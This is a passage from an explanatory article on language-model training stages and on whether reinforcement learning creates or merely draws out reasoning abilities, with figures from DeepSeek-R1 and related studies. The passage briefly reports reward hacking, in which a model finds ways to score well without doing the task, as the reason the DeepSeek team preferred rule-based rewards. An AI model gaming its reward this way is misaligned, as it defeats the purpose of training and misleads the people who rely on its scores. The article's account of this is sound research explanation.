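# Pretraining and Reinforcement Learning as Sources of What Language Models Can Do

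## How one network is trained in several stages

A large language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly all current models use the transformer design, and developers train each of them in several stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it produces whole answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. The layers and connections stay the same throughout, but developers change the training text and the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing and that training reduces.

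From late 2024, models trained heavily with reinforcement learning became much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from the earlier pretraining.

### What the architecture fixes

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position draw information from earlier positions, and the network uses the vectors to compute how much weight each earlier position gets. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received, so later layers can still use what earlier ones produced. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score for each token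 in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. To write an answer, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Engineers choose a network's architecture before training begins: the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the form of the attention step. The weights, the numbers by which the layers multiply the vectors, start out random, and training adjusts them. For each batch of text, a program computes the loss, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower it, and moves the weight a little that way. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that started the present dispute, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion weights. Only 37 billion of them are used to process any one token, because the network sends each token through a few of its many parallel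 feed-forward blocks.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of stages, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the previous stage's weights. The final stage's dataset is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. A late stage can in principle change any weight, but it starts with a network that can already do a great deal, so it is hard to tell which stage an ability came from.

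### Pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning

For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A token that the network expected with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum. One that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss therefore rewards placing probability on whatever the writer wrote, true or false. It can still teach more than surface habits, since the last line of a worked solution is easier to predict for a network that can do the working.

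DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues describe the data as plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose, though they noticed that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included much mathematics and code, which they say gave the model many examples of written-out reasoning.

Mid-training keeps the next-token loss but changes the data. *ReMiT* (2026) describes two shifts that usually happen together. The mixture moves from general web text towards code, science and reasoning, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, falls from its plateau to nearly zero. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also includes extending the length of text a model can handle at once. Mid-training has no agreed definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces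 the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and also applies it to some architecture changes that make a model more efficient to run. These changes are a small exception to the rule that the design stays fixed.

Most experiments on reinforcement learning measure their gains from the base model, which is the network after pretraining and any mid-training. But mid-training data now often include reasoning traces, which are examples of the written working, or chain of thought, that a model produces before its answer. A gain measured from a model trained on these traces leaves out whatever they had already taught it. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, finds it unclear whether a "true base model" with little ability to reason in this way still exists, even inside the laboratories.

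Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is also next-token training, but on prompts paired with chosen answers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the training objectives for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute AI2. Its mid-training run starts after 1,907,359 steps of pretraining and applies cross-entropy, another name for the next-token loss, to all the text. SFT applies the same loss only to the assistant's tokens, so the network is not trained to predict the user's question. The loss rewards imitation of one particular answer, so a different but equally correct solution counts as an error wherever its tokens differ from the example.

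Many developers then add preference tuning, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how AI2 trained a generation of open models in this order, from pretraining through SFT and preference tuning to reinforcement learning. It also includes an experiment that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

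Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. The training set does not need to include worked solutions. The model samples several complete answers, called rollouts, to each question. The program compares each rollout's final result with the known answer, or runs its code against tests, and typically gives 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

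How much more probable depends on the algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the one behind much of this literature, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect from a partly written answer. GRPO drops that network and grades each rollout against the others for the same question. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

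$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model produces 8 rollouts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how a program computes the standard deviation. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 inside the square root gives +1.62 and −0.54.

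Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes a sound opening step less likely if the answer failed, and a mistake more likely if the answer came out right by luck. The updates begin to separate good steps from bad ones only when averaged over many rollouts.

If all 8 rollouts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) When the model never succeeds on a question, there is therefore nothing to reinforce, and much of the later argument refers back to this property. Rare successes are strongly reinforced. If 1 rollout in 8 is correct, its advantage is +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the rollouts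 agree. Some researchers have proposed removing the division, but the textbook notes that this weakens the signal from hard questions that the model only occasionally solves.

GRPO keeps the updates small in two ways. It clips the ratio between a rollout's probability under the updated weights and its probability when the model sampled it, so that one batch can't move the model too far. It also subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a reference copy. As in pretraining, the update changes the log-probabilities of tokens, but here the model wrote the text itself, and the update can lower those log-probabilities as well as raise them.

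### Counting success over many attempts

A score based on one answer per problem can't distinguish well between a problem that a model never solves and one that it solves once in fifty tries. For that, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from earlier work and gave it the estimator that is now standard. Drawing just k answers and checking whether any of them passes is noisy. They draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

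$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers, out of the n drawn, that contain no correct one.

With n = 100 samples, c = 2 correct, and k = 10, the fraction reduces to $(90 \times 89)/(100 \times 99) \approx 0.81$, so pass@10 is about 0.19. The simpler formula $1 - (1 - c/n)^k$ gives 0.18, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The same two successes give a pass@1 of 0.02 and a pass@50 of 0.75, so a claim about what a model "can" solve means little without a value for k.

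OpenAI's Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature, which controls how evenly sampling spreads over possible tokens, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety among the samples helps more when k is large. The pass@k formula assumes that the n answers are independent draws for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. At large k, lucky guesses can also count as successes.

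### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published two models and described how it had trained them. For the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the team skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. A short template contained instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, but no advice on how to reason. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for the required format. Guo and colleagues used fixed rules for both because they had found that using a neural network as the judge invites reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task.

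Each training step used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, but the team left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. The KL penalty was weak, and the team replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the weights close to the base model for long.

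Attention focused on the model's scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with numerical answers for strong high-school students. Pass@1, averaged over repeated samples, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, reported a final score of 71.0%. The revised text reports 77.9%, which Nature Asia repeated when *Nature* published the work later that year. Both versions report a score of 86.7% when the most common final answer among many samples is used.

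The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" was almost absent early on but surged after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the team raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Part of the gain therefore came with more computation per answer, so a comparison with a single short attempt by the base model doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the extra computation.

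R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a longer recipe that alternated SFT and reinforcement learning. The team first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of example answers, which people and another model had produced by rewriting R1-Zero's correct outputs in a conversational style. A round of reinforcement learning followed, with an added reward for staying in one language. The team then sampled the resulting model's answers to a wide set of questions and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions and other tasks, then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the full collection. A final round of reinforcement learning combined rule-based rewards with scores from networks trained on preferences. The team used the preference scores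 only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer exposure led to reward hacking.

Guo and colleagues scored the model after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another language model to rate the quality of the replies.

| Model | How the team produced it | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
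| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | SFT of the base model on the first few thousand examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT of the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

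Dev3 was trained from the base model by next-token training alone, and it did as well on AIME as R1-Zero had after 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. However, most of its training text came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. So next-token training is enough to teach the skill once suitable text exists, but this result leaves open what it took to produce that text.

Reinforcement learning had mixed results on smaller networks. Early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights gave no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the answers grew longer and repetitive. Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples, a case of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Size alone can't determine whether reinforcement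 learning works, because it raised Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for that model's ordinary instruction-tuned version.

Lambert puts R1's reinforcement learning at about 5% of the computing time used to pretrain its base model, though some later models have reversed that proportion. R1 also changed the field's practice. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, identifies it as the point at which large-scale reinforcement learning became central to the training recipe.

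Guo and colleagues made claims that support both sides of the argument that followed. They wrote that, given the right incentives in reinforcement learning, the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". But they also concluded that "pre-trained checkpoints inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and suggested that exposure to reasoning in the pretraining data lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning selects the good ones. A rise in pass@1 from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean either that the model acquired new methods or that it became reliable at methods it previously found once in fifty attempts.

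This raises two questions. The first is how far changes in loss and data, with the architecture held fixed, explain what a model learns, including its behavioural tendencies as well as its problem-solving skill. The second is how much of the gain in reasoning comes from the reward and how much from the base model. Answering the second requires a stated sampling budget, meaning the number and length of answers a model may produce when tested. Elicitation, or sharpening, means making the model reliably produce answers that the base model could already produce within that budget, while capability creation means enabling it to produce answers that the base model could not produce within the budget.

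## What a change of loss or data alone can explain

For a given prompt, a transformer's next-token probabilities depend only on its architecture and weights. The weights depend on their random starting values and on the training text, its order, the loss, and how long training lasted. The answer a user sees also depends on the prompt, the sampling temperature, and the maximum answer length. So if two networks share an architecture and only one solves a problem, the cause must lie in their training or their use.

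This argument is correct, but it doesn't identify the cause, because it would hold whether the model had learned everything or nothing from the reward. To find out which factor mattered, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed, which is difficult because changing the loss often means changing the training text too.

### Path-finding in star graphs

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small task on which ordinary next-token training fails. The task uses a star graph, in which several separate paths run outward from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's connections in random order, then names the centre and a goal, which is the far end of one path. The model must write out the nodes from the centre to the goal. Only the first step involves a choice, because the paths do not branch after that. The model can find the right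 first step by tracing back from the goal, since only one path leads there.

They trained three kinds of network on 200,000 such graphs: a small transformer starting from random weights, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The networks fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with $d$ paths, they were right about one time in $d$, no better than picking a path at random.

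The failure arises because, during training, the network predicts each node from an input that already contains the correct earlier nodes. It can therefore predict almost every node by looking up the connection that leads out of the previous one, without tracing the path back from the goal. Once it has learned this shortcut, only predicting the first node still requires tracing back. The training signal for doing so is nearly all-or-nothing, because one wrong lookup along the way usually makes the prediction wrong. To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first step. The networks almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

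Two changes to the training helped. The first replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with a dummy token, so the network had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the networks could not fit even the training data. The second wrote the target path backwards, starting at the goal, and even networks trained from scratch then learned the task. The loss was still next-token prediction, so the original failure came from combining that loss with a particular order of text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also changed only the data. It inserted a later stretch of the path into the training answers as a subgoal, and models then solved longer graphs.

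Researchers disagree about whether more data would also have been enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that the shortcut remains available however many examples there are, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also describes the failure as persisting with sufficient data. But in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), Trainin, Abend and colleagues trained left-to-right transformers to solve star graphs. They generated a fresh graph for every example, up to 50 million, and applied the loss to both the graph description and the answer. The number of examples needed rose steeply with graph size.

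Trainin and colleagues compared these models with diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order. The diffusion models used the same transformer backbone but needed far fewer examples. They filled in the path from the goal backwards, which turned a hard first choice into a series of easy lookups. When the researchers asked both kinds of model to write the path in reverse, the difference in data requirements disappeared. The diffusion models could also attend to tokens on both sides of a position, while the left-to-right models could attend only to earlier ones, so the comparison did not fully isolate the effect of the loss.

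Other losses have had mixed success. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that training a network to predict several future tokens at once solved star graphs on which next-token training failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several multi-token methods failed on some of the graphs, while training a network to predict its own next internal state worked on all of them. These experiments show that a loss and dataset can make a solution very hard to find even when the architecture can represent it. They don't show how often this happens with ordinary text, since the star graph was designed to expose the problem.

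### Facts asked in reverse

Reversed facts are a more natural test. A model that has learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" may be unable to name the director of that film. Researchers call this the reversal curse. The next-token loss trains a model to predict later words from earlier ones, and a model can learn to do that without learning to predict the earlier words from the later ones.

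Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, tested several losses on made-up pairs of keys and values. Models trained left to right were 100% accurate at producing the value from the key, and 0% accurate in the other direction. Adding copies of the text with the token order reversed did not help, because a name several tokens long then appears backwards too. Hiding a fixed share of the tokens and predicting them gave about 20% accuracy in both directions. When the share varied at random from none to all, accuracy reached 100% in both. On fictional biographies, the variable-rate method recovered 68% of names from birth dates, while left-to-right training recovered none. The main experiments used a different architecture for each loss, but Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results with a single architecture.

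The approach also works at larger scale. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights that learns by restoring randomly hidden tokens. At 1 billion weights, they compared LLaDA with a left-to-right model that had the same data and architecture, except that LLaDA could attend in both directions. Across model sizes, the two approaches did about equally well on six standard tasks. On a test of completing poems in reverse, LLaDA scored 42.4, Qwen2.5 7B 38.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 34.3. That result is weaker evidence about the effect of the loss, because the three models also differed in training data and other respects.

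Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that the change of loss is only part of the explanation. Hiding the first word of "A is B" trains the network to recover A when B is on the right. The reversed question puts B on the left, and nothing in the loss itself links the two cases. Jeon and colleagues prove that shared weights link them in a one-layer model. The network stores the association from B to A in a form that does not depend on position, and position affects only how strongly attention retrieves it. When they altered how the network encoded position, the transfer changed as their theory predicted. The architecture therefore still matters, even though training does not change it, because it determines what a network can carry over from one case to another.

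Changing the data can also help, even when the attention and loss stay the same. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, kept an ordinary left-to-right model and placed a partly hidden copy of each sentence before the full sentence. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 45.0% for fictional celebrities and 16.7% for statements about nonsense words. When they never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored the fact a second time instead of learning that it can be reversed.

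### The policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1

The step from next-token prediction to reward looks like a bigger change of loss than any of these, but the algebra brings the two close together. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the complete answer $y$ to the question $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward,

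$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y).$$

There are far too many possible answers for a program to compute this sum. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992, estimates it by sampling answers from the model and averaging.

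If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong answers drop out. Writing $p$ for the total probability that the model gives to correct answers,

$$\nabla J = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[ \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\big|\; y \text{ is correct} \big].$$

SFT and REINFORCE both use the gradient $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which SFT computes on example answers and REINFORCE computes on answers sampled from the model. On average, a REINFORCE update is therefore an SFT update on the model's own correct answers, multiplied by the fraction of its answers that are correct.

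Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) keeps the correct rollouts and trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Because it averages over only the correct rollouts, its update follows the gradient of $\log p$ rather than of $p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that several popular algorithms each raise some increasing function of $p$. The functions differ in slope, which determines how much weight each algorithm gives to easy and hard questions.

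| Algorithm | What it raises | Slope at p = 0.01 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RFT, many samples | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, idealised | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

For a single question, putting all the probability on correct answers is optimal under all three objectives. With many questions, the weighting can affect what the model learns first. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$.

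With a limited number of samples, RFT raises something a little different. If a program draws $M$ answers to each question and skips any question with no correct answer, the formula that Davis and Recht derive simplifies to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\text{pass@}k}{k}.$$

Drawing more samples therefore adds terms that reward success within more attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this property by averaging over only the successful rollouts, so the objective moves closer to the log-likelihood of success as the number of rollouts grows. In REINFORCE, by contrast, extra rollouts only reduce the noise in an estimate of how to raise pass@1.

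Like GRPO, REINFORCE and RFT have nothing to reinforce when $p$ is zero. Davis and Recht conclude that no refinement of the policy gradient can overcome this limit when neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

### Whose text, which answers, and when

Over a whole training run, reinforcement learning still differs from ordinary SFT. The model learns from its own answers instead of someone else's, so the training text changes as the model changes. Most algorithms also lower the probability of wrong answers.

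Pushing wrong answers down matters less than it may seem. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own answers is zero. Subtracting a fixed baseline $b$ from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big].$$

Lowering the probability of wrong answers has the same average effect as raising the probability of right ones, but the effects differ in any one batch. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, REINFORCE without a baseline updates on only the two correct answers, while GRPO updates on all eight. The average effects are also no longer exactly equal when training uses clipping or repeated updates on one batch.

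Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested these differences while studying forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new one. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO, and measured its scores on six unrelated benchmarks. They ran dozens of settings for each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Models trained with SFT improved on the new task but became substantially worse at the old skills, while models trained with GRPO kept nearly all of theirs. The GRPO training included no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

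To separate the possible causes, they compared four methods on the science questions.

| Method | Whose answers | Pushes wrong answers down | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model's own | No | Low |
| SFT | Another source | No | High |
| SimPO | Other sources | Yes | High |

The outcome depended on whose answers the model trained on. Shenfeld and colleagues contrast this result with a study by Lai and colleagues, which had attributed the outcome to the use of wrong answers in training. The test doesn't fully isolate the source of the answers, because SimPO, a preference-tuning method, also uses a different loss.

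Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on its own answers stays close to where it started. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.10, another correct answer 0.02, and wrong answers the remaining 0.88. If only the correct answers are kept, their probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17. The KL divergence from the old distribution is $-\log 0.12 \approx 2.1$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. SFT on examples that all show the second answer would also make the model always right, but with a divergence of $-\log 0.02 \approx 3.9$. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the policy gradient converges to the closest fully correct solution that the network can represent.

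They then checked whether this distance predicts forgetting. In a small image task where many labellings counted as correct, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. For the language models, the figure was 71%. On the image task, they could also work out which labels would move the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the advantage did not require a reward, as long as someone could supply the right examples.

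Forgetting depends partly on how recently the training answers were generated. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT across several tasks and model families. SFT on answers from the starting model did not close the gap, but SFT caused substantially less forgetting when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

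### Generalisation after SFT and reinforcement learning

The influential paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and RL using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts both text and images. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model combines four card values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a street-navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompts stated the new rules.

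Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, and then used equal computation. The table gives success rates under the changed rules, measured per step for V-IRL.

| Task | Starting checkpoint (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
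| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning also helped when only the images changed. Reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised accuracy on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while further SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

These results have limits. The 1.3% score on V-IRL is lower than random choice among the four turns would give, which suggests that the model kept answering with compass directions. The reinforcement learning also let the model revise its answers after feedback from the checking program. In the text version of GeneralPoints, reinforcement learning with ten rounds of checking raised the score under the new rule by 5.99 points, but with one round it raised the score by only 0.48. Without the earlier SFT, the base model rambled and the reinforcement learning runs failed to improve. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under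 the new rule when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

Later experiments gave SFT better data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) traces part of the failure to prompts that never vary, which let a model ignore the instructions. Varying the prompts removed this shortcut, and adding chains of thought to the examples helped models handle harder problems, such as larger puzzle grids. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement-learning baselines on the paper's tests.

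Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the amount of data in a larger study, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question did worse than reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning had used eight answers per question, so they built larger SFT datasets to match. With about 39,000 correct answers, the number seen during reinforcement learning, SFT came close to the same score. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers as further examples to imitate brought SFT level or slightly ahead.

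Imitating wrong answers helped, which is surprising because reinforcement learning makes such answers less likely. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these answers contain sound intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, and that models trained on these datasets used those methods more often on the other tasks. The best mixture took 90% of its answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, and training on it generalised better than reinforcement learning.

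Answer format may explain some of the difference in these scores. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2% and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question gave 1.1%, far below what guessing would give, so the grading program probably failed to find an answer in most of the replies. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that poor generalisation after SFT may reflect unfavourable training conditions rather than a limit of the method.

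### What distillation shows

Distillation separates finding a good answer from learning to produce it. R1-Dev3 has already shown that next-token training can match the AIME score of a model trained with reward. In a smaller and more controlled version of this test, Hou and colleagues trained the original base model only on correct answers from their reinforcement-learning model, one per question. The distilled model scored 13.8% on AIME 2024, against 14.2% for the reinforcement-learning model, and both scored 74.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The distilled model did not keep all of the gains on other reasoning tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on a reinforcement-learning model's outputs also reproduced that model's balance between learning and forgetting.

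So neither the next-token loss nor the architecture prevents a network from learning to reason at this level. But someone or something had to produce the text, and in these cases a search guided by reward did. Another network could then learn to reason this way from that text through next-token training, without repeating the search.

Distillation on R1's training examples improved Qwen2.5-32B more than reinforcement learning did, but those examples came from a much larger network, so the extra gain may reflect that network's pretraining as well as its reinforcement learning. A jump in score after SFT also does not always mean that the model has acquired an ability. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes a result in which as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Ten faulty examples can hardly teach a model mathematics,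 so they probably changed how it used abilities it already had.

RFT also shows that loss and data are not always separate causes. It uses the next-token loss throughout, and the reward only determines which answers enter the training set. One can describe the same updates as a change of data or, following Davis and Recht, as a change of objective. It is more useful to ask how often the base model would have produced such answers without the reward.

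### Longer answers give the network more steps

A network with fixed weights can also do more when it writes a longer answer. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, so a transformer with 60 layers can carry out only 60 steps in sequence, one per layer, before it chooses a token. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but that doesn't help when each result depends on the last. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so an answer of 1,000 tokens allows up to about 60,000 steps in sequence.

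If someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then swaps the cups 1,000 times, a model that must name the final cup immediately has to combine all the swaps within its layers. If it instead writes down the ball's position after each swap, it needs only one simple lookup at a time.

Computer scientists have made this precise by asking which problems a transformer could solve with ideal weights. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, even if the circuits grow wider for longer inputs. With a long enough chain of thought, transformers reach larger classes, including PTIME, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that PTIME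 is much larger than TC⁰. With no limit on the chain's length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proofs use the written tokens to record the machine's state and memory after each step.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) adds experiments in which writing out steps helps networks with few layers on problems of this kind. Transformers can also gain computing power without writing anything out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which do this by running the same layers repeatedly.

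These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. On the star graphs, the networks could represent the solution but failed to learn it. Bachmann and Nagarajan point to theoretical work in which some multi-step tasks become learnable when the training examples include the intermediate steps. In the star graph, the helpful steps are the nodes from the goal back to the centre, and the ordinary training answers don't provide them before the network has to make its first choice.

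Reinforcement learning usually leaves a model free to write intermediate steps, so *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which studies planning without writing out steps, trained its models with next-token prediction on the final answer alone. R1-Zero's longer answers let it do many times more sequential computation without a change in architecture. The reward favoured long reasoning when it led to correct answers, but a prompt or worked examples can also lengthen a model's answers.

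## The view that reinforcement learning draws out what pretraining taught

People who hold this view accept that reinforcement learning makes models far more useful. They argue that it does so by making the base model's rare good answers common, and that pretraining had already determined which problems the model could solve. The idea predates RLVR and began as a claim about chatbots.

### The 2023 claim about alignment tuning

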